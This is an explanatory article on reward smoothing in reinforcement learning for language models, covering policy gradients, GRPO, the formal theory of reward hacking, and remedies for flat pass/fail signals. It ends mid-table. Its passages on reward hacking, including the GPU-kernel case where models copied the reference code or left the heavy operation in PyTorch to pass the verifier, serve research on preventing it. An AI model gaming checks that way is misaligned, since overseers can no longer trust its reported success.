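# Smoothing discontinuous rewards without letting the policy exploit them

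## Pass/fail rewards, smoothed rewards and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grading procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Many rewards in current use are discontinuous, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a click lands on a button. If training makes little progress on such a reward, a designer may replace it with a graded version that gives partial credit for near misses. This is called reward smoothing, and its main risk is that the graded version can also reward behaviour that the original would not.

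### One coding task

Suppose the prompt $x$ asks for a function that sorts a list of dates, and the designer has written ten tests for it. The model being trained, called the *policy*, has parameters $\theta$ and assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every program $y$ it could write. A *verifier*, here a script that runs the ten tests, decides whether a program passes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the same arrangement, in which a compiler checks code against predefined test cases.

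The designer wants all ten tests to pass, so the *exact reward* $R(y)$ is 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. A reward with only these two values is a *pass/fail reward*. A reward of $k/10$ for a program that passes $k$ tests would be a *smoothed reward*, because it rises with each test passed, whereas the exact reward jumps from 0 to 1 between nine tests and ten.

Some tasks, such as writing a tactful apology, can't be graded by a script. For these, trainers use a *reward model*, a neural network that has learned to score answers, usually from human or AI preferences between them. Whether a script or a reward model does the grading, training often includes a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure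 of how far one probability distribution departs from another.) A coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### Why the expected reward has a slope even when the reward jumps

Training adjusts $\theta$, and through $\theta$ the odds of each program. The quantity to raise is the expected reward, an average over everything the policy might write:

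$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

$R(y)$ jumps from one program to the next, but it does not depend on $\theta$. Only the network's probabilities of sampling each program do, and they vary smoothly with $\theta$. $J$ is therefore a sum of smooth functions with fixed weights, so it is smooth however abruptly $R$ jumps.

Its gradient, the direction in which $J$ rises fastest, takes two steps to find. Differentiating the sum gives $\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, one can replace $\nabla \pi$ with $\pi \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the sum back into an average over samples from the policy:

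$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the *policy gradient*. A trainer estimates it by sampling programs, multiplying each program's reward by the direction that makes that program more likely, and averaging the results. This doesn't require the derivative of $R$.

Suppose a policy tries to click a button that extends 10 pixels either side of its centre. The policy aims at a point on a line, and its clicks land around that point with a random spread (standard deviation) of 5 pixels. Each click scores 1 if it hits and 0 if it misses, but the hit rate changes smoothly with where the policy aims. The rate is about 95% when the policy aims at the centre, 50% at the button's edge, and roughly 3 in 100,000 at 30 pixels from the centre.

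### What goes wrong in practice

The far end of that hump shows the commonest trouble, a flat signal. A slope exists 30 pixels out, but almost every affordable sample of clicks consists entirely of misses, and misses contribute nothing to the estimate. The same happens with programs. If the policy solves the task 1% of the time, sixteen attempts all fail in 85% of cases. (How often this happens in real training runs is a matter for the next section.)

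High variance is a separate problem that remains even when some samples succeed. With the same 1% pass rate and sixteen attempts, the standard error of the measured pass rate is about 2.5 percentage points, two and a half times the rate itself. Lambert notes that sparse rewards make this worse because the samples' rewards are either 0 or 1 rather than close together. The update then depends heavily on which few attempts happened to pass.

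Pass/fail rewards remain a problem for methods that must differentiate through the reward. *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators* (Levy and Ermon, 2018) compares two ways of estimating a gradient. The score-function method is the policy gradient described above, which works with any reward but has high variance. The pathwise method writes the output as a function of the parameters and some independent noise, then calculates how a small parameter change affects the output and, through it, the reward. It has lower variance, but it needs the reward's derivative, and a step has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jump, where it has none. When the aim is at the button's edge, moving it one pixel inward raises the hit rate by about 8 percentage points, but the pathwise estimate is zero for every click. Levy and Ermon therefore replaced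 threshold rewards with a steep S-shaped curve before differentiating.

A deterministic policy always gives the same output for the same input, so its clicks have no spread to average over, and the expected reward is itself a step function. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) is an attempt to solve this problem. Its test tasks include simulated locomotion in which the reward changes only when forward speed crosses a bin boundary.

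Only methods that differentiate through the reward strictly need a smoothed reward. When the signal is flat or noisy, more samples per prompt, easier prompts or a better baseline may fix the problem without changing the designer's goal.

### The advantage in a group of eight

A baseline is a number subtracted from every reward before the update. It can cut the gradient's variance a good deal without changing its average. The average stays the same because the probabilities always sum to 1, which makes the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ zero. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

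*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap way to get a baseline, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The trainer samples $G$ answers to one prompt and compares each with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In training on checkable problems $r_i$ is commonly a verifier's 1 or 0, which is how *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes it out. (The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy.)

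In an example group of eight attempts at the date-sorting task, two pass all ten tests. Under the pass/fail reward, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Under the smoothed reward of $k/10$, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.360.

| Tests passed | Number of programs | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Smoothed reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +1.04 |
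| 9 | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.9 | +0.76 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.6 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.3 | −0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.0 | −1.74 |

The programs that pass nine tests have changed sign. Under the exact reward the update makes them less likely, and under the smoothed reward it makes them more likely, though neither of them works. That may be exactly what the designer wants, if nine tests are a stage on the way to ten. It may also teach the policy to write programs that stay at nine. (The figures divide by the group size inside the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give +1.62 and −0.54 in the pass/fail column, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things on which the estimate depends.)

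If all eight programs fail, every reward equals the mean and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, so every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing about that prompt from such a *flat group*.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward differences within a group. If one program in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If all eight fail, and a graded score gives 0.51 to one of them and 0.50 to the rest, the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38, apart from the effect of the small constant. A designer who adds a tiny graded bonus as a tie-breaker may expect it to have a tiny influence on training, but it has a full-sized influence in groups where the rewards would otherwise be equal.

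Lambert describes the general form of this bias, in which groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong get larger advantages because their standard deviation is low. One variant of GRPO therefore skips dividing by the standard deviation. This puts less weight on hard prompts where only a few attempts succeed, and those prompts can be the most informative.

### Thresholds in the goal and accidents in the reward model

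The designer introduced all the jumps in reward discussed so far. In pass/fail tasks, the threshold is part of the goal. A program that sorts most dates correctly may be useless, and a click beside the button does nothing. Smoothing the reward deliberately departs from that goal, so if the exact and smoothed rewards disagree, the exact one is right.

Learned reward models have unintended jumps. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019 and scored eight answers, six of them correct. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, although both answers are equally good. Jack Sock, who did not win, got −18.8, slightly more than Farah.

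Viswanathan and colleagues separate two properties that a single accuracy figure combines. *Discriminative ability* is the probability that the better of two unequal answers gets the higher score. *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good answers get the same score, within some tolerance. On the Wimbledon question, at a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25%. A result on one question is weak evidence about a model in general, but Viswanathan and colleagues also show mathematically that a reward model can rank every better answer above every worse one and still score equal answers differently. These differences follow from features of the answers, so a policy can learn to produce the features that score well. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training after observing that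 they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale runs.

When a jump in the score is accidental, the raw score is already wrong, and the right standard is the quality that the reward model was meant to estimate. Smoothing or rounding the score can bring it closer to that standard. When the reward is "all tests pass", the raw reward is already the standard, so smoothing can only move away from it. A designer needs to know which case applies before judging any of the methods in the later sections.

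### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means that a policy raises its training reward while doing worse, or no better, by the reward the designer meant. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this is possible. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total rewards of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

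$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

This means that the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A pair does not count if one reward ranks the two policies equally, even if the other ranks one higher.

In the coding task, suppose program A passes all ten tests, B passes nine and C passes none. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time scores 0.5 under both the exact and smoothed rewards. A policy that writes A 40% of the time and B 60% scores 0.4 under the exact reward but 0.94 under the smoothed one. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable, although the smoothed reward never ranks a failing program above a passing one. Checking that a smoothing preserves the order of individual outputs is not enough, because training compares mixtures of outputs.

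Skalse and colleagues asked how often a pair of rewards escapes this. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it has two exceptions. A reward is *trivial* on a set of policies if all of them earn the same under it. Two rewards are *equivalent* on the set if they put its policies in the same order, ties included. The theorem concerns any set of policies that contains an open set, which means, roughly, that it contains some policy together with every policy close to it. If two rewards are both non-trivial on such a set, and the pair is unhackable there, then the two rewards are equivalent there. (In their abstract Skalse and colleagues name only the constant reward as an exception, but the theorem also exempts equivalent rewards.)

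*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the result from the gradients of the two expected rewards. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so it is linear in those frequencies and has a constant gradient. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change of policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other. An open set of policies has room for that change because it allows small changes in every direction.

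For a single prompt and the set of all policies, the only smoothings that escape are the ones that multiply the exact reward by a positive number and add a constant. Those leave the jump where it was. Any smoothing that pays some failures more than others reorders some policies. (Tasks with several steps allow certain extra payments for progress that keep the order intact; a later section covers them.)

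Narrowing the set of policies does not necessarily help. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies to the set of all policies that come close to the best smoothed score, and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies. On a finite set, however, every reward can be paired with at least one other reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it and still cannot be hacked, provided the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* added this condition to the original statement.

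Even when a safe proxy reward exists, a plausible choice of proxy may not be safe. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns the same reward for each. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, this reward is unhackable. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the robot earns more for cleaning the other two, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning only the third. Giving equal credit for each of ten tests relies on the same unstated assumption about their relative importance.

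### Why safety depends on what training can reach

The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same objection, that knowing two rewards are hackable does not reveal whether the trained policy will do well or badly. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) address a narrower question that is closer to what a designer wants to know. They call a reward misspecified if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the best policy.

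By that test, the $k/10$ reward for the coding task is fine in principle, because a policy that always writes A maximises both the smoothed and the exact reward. The same reward is a problem if the policy practically never writes A, because training then can't reach the policy that always does. The best policy it can reach under the smoothed reward writes B every time, and its exact score is zero.

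That set depends partly on the starting model, the length of training and the KL penalty. A neural network cannot represent every policy, so the theorem's condition may not hold for the set it can represent. For infinite sets that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues give one example with a safe pair and one without. They conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting the possible policies or the optimisation, unless one gives up optimising a reward altogether.

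Common practice, however, has been moving toward a weaker KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath*, which scored answers with a reward model, used a coefficient of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to movement since the last replacement. Lambert reports that many training setups with verifiable rewards use no KL penalty. A designer who adds partial credit to one of these recipes therefore has little to keep the policy near its starting point.

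## Checking whether the reward needs smoothing

A pass/fail reward gives a policy something to learn from as long as the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A trainer can measure this before changing the reward, by sampling answers from the starting model and counting the passes. If the count shows a flat signal, several remedies leave the exact reward alone, and they are usually worth pricing before any smoothing. (This applies to policy-gradient methods, not to those that differentiate through the reward.)

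### How often a group comes back flat

If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, a single attempt fails with probability $1-p$. The chance that $G$ independent attempts all fail is therefore

$$P(\text{all fail}) = (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate $p$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

At a 1% success rate, raising the attempts per group from 8 to 64 takes eight times as much sampling and still leaves more than half the groups without a success. When the success rate $p$ is small, a group needs about $0.7/p$ attempts for an even chance of at least one success and about $3/p$ for a 95% chance. At 1%, that is roughly 70 and 300 attempts.

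A group in which every attempt passes is also flat, so the total chance of a flat group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this to show that the success rate must lie between about 18% and 82% if at least 80% of groups are to contain both right and wrong answers. That range matches the formula for groups of eight. With groups of 64, the same requirement allows success rates from 2.5% to 97.5%.

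An average success rate can greatly understate how many groups are flat. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports prompt-by-prompt success rates for Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The average was 32.5%. With two attempts per prompt, applying the formula to that average predicts that 56% of groups are flat, but the rate calculated from the individual prompts was 90%. The model never solved 57.5% of the prompts and always solved 22.5%, and such prompts produce only flat groups. In a training run with four attempts per prompt, 69% of 800 logged groups were flat (about 55% all-fail and 14.5% all-pass).

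Trainers should log those two figures separately. If every attempt passes, the policy has little to learn from the prompt, and smoothing would only add a distraction. The all-fail groups, however, might justify a change. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance across training checkpoints. The correlation holds partly by construction, since a weaker model fails more problems outright, but the share is easy to track.

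A small sample can't show that the policy is unable to solve a prompt. After eight straight failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is still 31%. After 128 straight failures, it is about 2.3%.

### Reward variance and training time

More samples reduce the number of flat groups. A low success rate also flattens the expected reward itself, however, so training can be slow even with a perfectly measured gradient. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove this using a quantity they call *reward variance*. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi_\theta$ and a reward $r$, it is

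$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The variance of the reward is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers sampled independently from the policy. It is large when the policy is likely to write answers with very different rewards. For a pass/fail reward with success rate $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and 0.0099 at 1%.

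Reward variance is different from the variance of the gradient estimate, the sampling noise described earlier. Li and Ng (2025) point out in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that, in the extreme case, a policy certain of a wrong answer gets a gradient of exactly zero, so training cannot correct it.

Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on some prompt by an amount $\gamma$. Razin and colleagues' bound is

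$$t_\gamma \;\geq\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Here $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the starting policy, $r$ is the reward used in training, and the average is over the training prompts. The constant $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The bound holds for any reward used to measure progress, including the one the designer cares about. In the proof, low reward variance makes the gradient small at the start. The gradient could still grow quickly, so Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are also small, which keeps the parameters from moving far.

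Because of the cube root, this bound rises slowly as the variance falls. If the success rate drops from 50% to 1%, the variance falls by a factor of 25, but the minimum training time only about triples, other things being equal. Actual training can take much longer than the minimum.

Researchers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model ranks correctly, which doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A reward can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly the same score to every answer that the policy is likely to write, and Razin and colleagues prove that training on such a reward can take arbitrarily long. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, that a reward that gets almost every pair wrong can work faster if it scores one good answer well above the rest. The guarantee of speed weakens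 as the starting policy becomes less likely to write that good answer, so a better reward may not help a policy that almost never writes one.

Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used a high-quality reward model as the "ground truth" in place of human judgement. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by squeezing the ground-truth scores together without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale. The five learned models ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly, but their reward variances, which ranged from 0.314 to 0.630, were higher than the ground truth's 0.256 and the squeezed version's 0.111.

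Training on the squeezed version raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models even worked better than training directly on the ground truth. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and 0.83 with the gain in the ground truth. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the ground-truth gain. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of that gain, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations rest on about half a dozen rewards, none of which was pass/fail, although the theory extends to that case.

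This is good evidence that a policy can, for a while, learn faster from an inexact reward than from an exact one. With longer training, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall as the policy exploited them.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward, so a trainer has to measure it on the model about to be trained. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the variance a hundredfold but doesn't help, because it also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this scaling left the trends unchanged. More variance isn't always better either, because score gaps between equally good answers also add to it (see the section on capping and rounding).

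### Remedies that keep the exact reward

The simplest remedy is a larger group, meaning more attempts per prompt. When Nie and colleagues went from four attempts to eight, accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 28.4% to 81.7%. The untrained model scored 25.5%. The number of training steps stayed the same, so the model had to generate twice as many answers. Such a large increase suggests that four attempts were too few for this setup, but other setups may gain much less.

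Nie and colleagues also tried replacing the group average with a fixed baseline, so that a pass always has an advantage of +1 and a failure −1. This reached 73.8% with four attempts and 85.8% with eight, without extra sampling, though runs with four attempts ranged from 64.6% to 90.1%. With the fixed baseline, a group in which every attempt fails makes those wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers, including right ones. The average push toward right answers shrinks as the success rate falls, so the fixed baseline won't help much on a prompt that the policy almost never solves.

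Very large groups can take less compute time than their size suggests. *BroRL* (2025) used hundreds to thousands of attempts per prompt and nearly doubled the throughput of an earlier method on the same hardware, partly because larger batches kept the processors busier. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) argues for another way to save compute, which is to move attempts from easy prompts, where extra ones add little, to hard prompts that have not yet produced a success.

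*DAPO* (2025), an open training system for language models, discards flat groups instead. It keeps sampling prompts until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers. When its developers added this to their other changes, the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50. Training needed more samples but fewer steps, and total training time hardly changed. The amount of extra sampling depends on the share of groups that are flat. At the 69% that Nie and colleagues logged, a trainer would need to sample about three groups to get one usable group. At a 1% success rate with groups of eight, it would need about thirteen. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes GRESO, a variant that saves compute by predicting which prompts will be uninformative and skipping them.

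Evidence that this filter helps is mixed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it used more compute without improving accuracy with groups of eight. The paper attributes this to filtering that can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave the wrong ones. DAPO's published rule keeps or drops whole groups, so the result may reflect a different implementation. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter discards hard prompts because they are hard, and training drifts toward problems of medium difficulty. Discarding flat groups therefore makes batches more useful but doesn't help the policy on the prompts that produced those groups.

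Adding easier prompts can help when a model never earns a reward. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) chose a task that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved, finding a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes. Training with a pass/fail reward didn't work, and neither did three methods designed for rare rewards. The model learned the original task when they mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes, without changing the reward or the algorithm.

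Graphs that were too easy did not help. After training on graphs with two branches, the model often explored only two branches of the hard ones too. Training on a mixture of every available difficulty did work, so the designer does not have to guess the right level. These results come from one artificial task and one small model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that the kind of preparatory task matters as well as its difficulty. A model was trained on puzzles in an invented programming language, where the target task was to recognise patterns in coloured tape. Training first on related pattern puzzles led to near-complete mastery, while training first on number-comparison puzzles of similar difficulty did not help.

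If no easier prompts exist, a trainer can make some by supplying the beginning of a reference solution and letting the policy finish it. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) does this for hard reasoning problems. A policy under ordinary group-relative training solved only about 35% of these problems within 16 attempts. Longer beginnings nearly always raised the success rate. The method needs reference solutions, and the policy must eventually solve problems without them.

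A stronger starting model raises $p$ on every prompt, but each sample and update takes more compute. A later section covers another option, adding noise to the actions or rewards.

### When the only rewarded outputs are hacks

All these remedies assume that a rewarded output is a good one. A pass/fail reward is accurate only to the extent that its verifier checks what the designer meant, and on a hard task, an output that tricks the verifier can earn more reward than the many attempts that fail.

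*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. Incorrect kernels scored 0, and correct ones scored 0.3 plus their speed relative to a reference implementation in PyTorch, a standard software library. The reward therefore varied with speed among correct kernels, but for a model that seldom wrote a correct one, it worked much like pass/fail.

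In early runs by Baronio and colleagues, smaller models, such as a 7-billion-parameter one, often hacked the reward. The task was to write a new kernel, but the models copied the reference implementation, wrapped it in error-handling code or inherited its method. A copy could pass because the verifier tested correctness by comparing outputs with the reference. Baronio and colleagues think the hacked kernels were probably the only ones with a positive reward, and that normalisation then reinforced them disproportionately. They did not isolate this cause in an experiment, but the arithmetic supports it. If one of the 16 kernels sampled per task is a hack that scores and the fifteen honest attempts get 0, the hack's advantage is +3.87 and each honest attempt's is −0.26. If half the attempts earn the same positive reward and the rest get 0, each success has an advantage of only +1.

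Some methods deliberately strengthen this boost for rare successes. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), for example, amplifies rare correct answers to hard maths problems. This is reasonable when the verifier is reliable, but with a weak verifier it would also amplify hacks, which are wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

Larger groups don't fix this either. If a sample is a real solution with probability $p$ and a successful hack with probability $h$, the first rewarded output is a hack with probability $h/(h+p)$, whatever the group size. With $p$ at 0.1% and $h$ at 1%, this probability is 91%. Discarding groups whose rewards are all equal removes the ones where every sample failed and keeps the ones that contain both a hack and a failure.

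Baronio and colleagues raised $p$ by switching to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, and lowered $h$ by tightening the checks. On tasks that called for merging several operations into one kernel, the stronger model still sometimes hacked the reward by merging the trivial operations and leaving the compute-heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. The team then gave a score of 0 to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

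### When to leave the reward and when to smooth it

A sparse reward is not in itself a reason to smooth. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) shows that making a task's rewards denser can lower the success rate. The best case for smoothing in these experiments comes from Sun and colleagues' pattern puzzles, which their 4-billion-parameter model never solved in 128 attempts. Training on a pass/fail reward stalled. Rewarding the share of tests passed got learning started, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. When they used that reward only as a warm-up and then returned to pass/fail, the full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then climbed to nearly 100%. On a harder family of puzzles, training with the warm-up failed too.

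Prakash and Buvanesh's denser rewards scored each step by letting a model finish the answer from there and checking the result. They didn't help because every finished answer failed the check, which left the denser reward as flat as the original. This helps to separate the two cases, since Sun and colleagues' test counts differed from one failing program to the next. A denser reward needs such differences to work, but they may not be enough. When Prakash and Buvanesh used a stronger model to finish the answers, at least half of the steps got a signal, and training still failed.

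For a policy-gradient method with a pass/fail reward, this evidence supports the following order of checks:

1. Read a sample of the rewarded outputs. If some are hacks, repair the verifier first, because larger groups and smoothing would both go on rewarding them.
2. Count mixed, all-fail and all-pass groups on the model that is about to be trained. If most groups are mixed, leave the reward alone. If most are all-pass, find harder prompts.
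3. If the all-fail prompts have a small but measurable success rate, compare the cost of about $3/p$ attempts with the budget. Where it is affordable, keep the exact reward and enlarge the groups for those prompts. A fixed baseline is worth trying as well.
4. If hundreds of attempts produce no success, mix in easier related prompts, supply partial solutions or start from a stronger model. Keep the hard prompts in the mixture, since Baronio and colleagues saw the reward level off quickly when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on easy tasks alone.
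5. Smooth the reward if those options fail or cost too much, and if the new score differs among the failed outputs that the policy currently writes. Plan from the start to return to the exact reward once full successes appear often enough to train on.

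## Replacing a step with a slope

The most direct way to smooth a pass/fail reward needs a *margin*, a number $h$ that is zero or more for every output that passes and negative for every output that fails. For a click on the button that extends 10 pixels either side of its centre, $h$ could be 10 minus the click's distance from the centre in pixels. The exact reward is a step in $h$, and the smoothed reward replaces the step with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid $\sigma$:

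$$R(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & h \ge 0 \\ 0 & h < 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \tilde R_a(h) = \sigma(ah) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-ah}}$$

The number $a$ sets the steepness. A small $a$ gives a long, gentle slope, and a large $a$ gives a curve that looks much like the step. The curve passes through 0.5 at the threshold for any $a$. The steepness also depends on the units of $h$, since the same $a$ gives a much steeper curve when $h$ is measured in pixels than when it is measured in screen widths.

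The *band* is the range around the threshold where the curve differs noticeably from the step. If we count differences above 0.05 as noticeable, the band extends $2.9/a$ on either side of the threshold, which is 0.59 at $a = 5$ and 0.059 at $a = 50$.

Some tasks have no usable margin. A verifier that returns only "pass" or "fail" doesn't supply one, and Levy and Ermon point out that a smooth stand-in is hard to construct when the state is a high-dimensional image, as in Atari video games. (Random noise can produce the same curve without a formula for it; a later section covers this.)

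### What Levy and Ermon proved

Levy and Ermon's S-shaped curve was this sigmoid. One of their tasks was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and the reward jumps to 1 at a certain position. They trained on smoothed rewards in three of their four control tasks, measured the results by the actual reward, and reported that the smoothing did no harm. They also tried the smoothed rewards on A3C, a standard policy-gradient method that doesn't need smoothing, and got comparable scores on these tasks.

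The paper supports the method with a convergence result. If the exact reward is 1 inside a closed and bounded target region and 0 elsewhere, there is a sequence of smooth rewards $r_1, r_2, \dots$ with the following property. If $\pi_n$ is the best policy under $r_n$, then from every starting state the value of $\pi_n$ approaches the value of the best policy under the exact reward.

This result concerns a limit and gives no guarantee at any fixed $a$. It doesn't quite cover the sigmoid either, because the proof builds its rewards from bump functions. These equal 1 throughout the target and fall to 0 just outside it, whereas the sigmoid equals 0.5 at the threshold however large $a$ is. The result also leaves open whether training will find the best policy.

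The most important restriction is that the proof covers only deterministic outcomes with a single reward at the end. The proof shows that the final states get ever closer to the target, but they could do so without ever entering it. The smooth rewards must therefore also be strictly less than 1 outside the target.

In that deterministic setting, the sigmoid is safe at any steepness. It rises with $h$, so the outcome with the highest margin earns the most, and that outcome passes if any available outcome does. This guarantee fails when outcomes are random, because a policy then earns an average over them, and also when rewards add up over time. At $a = 5$, two steps at $h = -0.1$ earn 0.76 in total, while one success at $h = 0.1$ and one bad failure earn 0.62.

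### Why a small approximation error is out of reach

A designer might hope to settle the matter by keeping the smoothed reward close to the exact one. Suppose the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every output. Then any policy's expected rewards, $J$ under the exact reward and $\tilde J$ under the smoothed one, also differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the exact reward and $\tilde\pi$ for the best under the smoothed reward:

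$$J(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde J(\tilde\pi) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \tilde J(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

The middle inequality holds because no policy scores higher than $\tilde\pi$ under the smoothed reward. So if training on the smoothed reward finds the best policy for it, that policy scores at most $2\varepsilon$ below the optimum under the original reward.

For a step, this guarantee is empty. Just below the threshold the exact reward is 0, and at the threshold it is 1. A continuous function takes nearly the same value in both places, so it must be wrong by at least half the jump in one of them. That makes $2\varepsilon$ at least 1, and a reward between 0 and 1 can't lose more than 1 anyway. A larger $a$ doesn't help, since it confines the error to a narrower band without reducing the worst case. (The exception is a task where no output can land near the threshold,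 as when $h$ counts whole tests. A curve can then be accurate on every possible output, but only if it is steep enough to bring the jump back.)

Averaging the error over a policy's outputs gives a more useful bound. The sigmoid's error at margin $h$ is $e_a(h) = 1/(1+e^{a|h|})$, and the same chain of inequalities yields

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e_a(h)] + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[e_a(h)]$$

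The slope's effect depends on how much of each policy's output lies in the band. The extra reward below the threshold and the lost reward above it cancel if a policy's outputs fall evenly on both sides, but nothing offsets the extra reward if they all fall just short.

$\tilde\pi$ is the result of training, so its outputs may be distributed differently from the starting policy's. Training moves outputs toward higher reward, and in the failing half of the band the smoothed reward is higher than the step reward. A designer who finds 5% of the starting policy's outputs in the band therefore can't conclude that the smoothing is nearly harmless, because the share could be 90% by the end of training.

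### A near miss that outscores a real success

Suppose policy A always just misses, with $h = -0.1$. Policy B succeeds 40% of the time, with $h = 0.1$, and otherwise fails badly, with $h = -2$. Under the exact reward, A earns 0 and B earns 0.4.

| Steepness $a$ | A's smoothed reward | B's smoothed reward | Slope of the curve at $h = -2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
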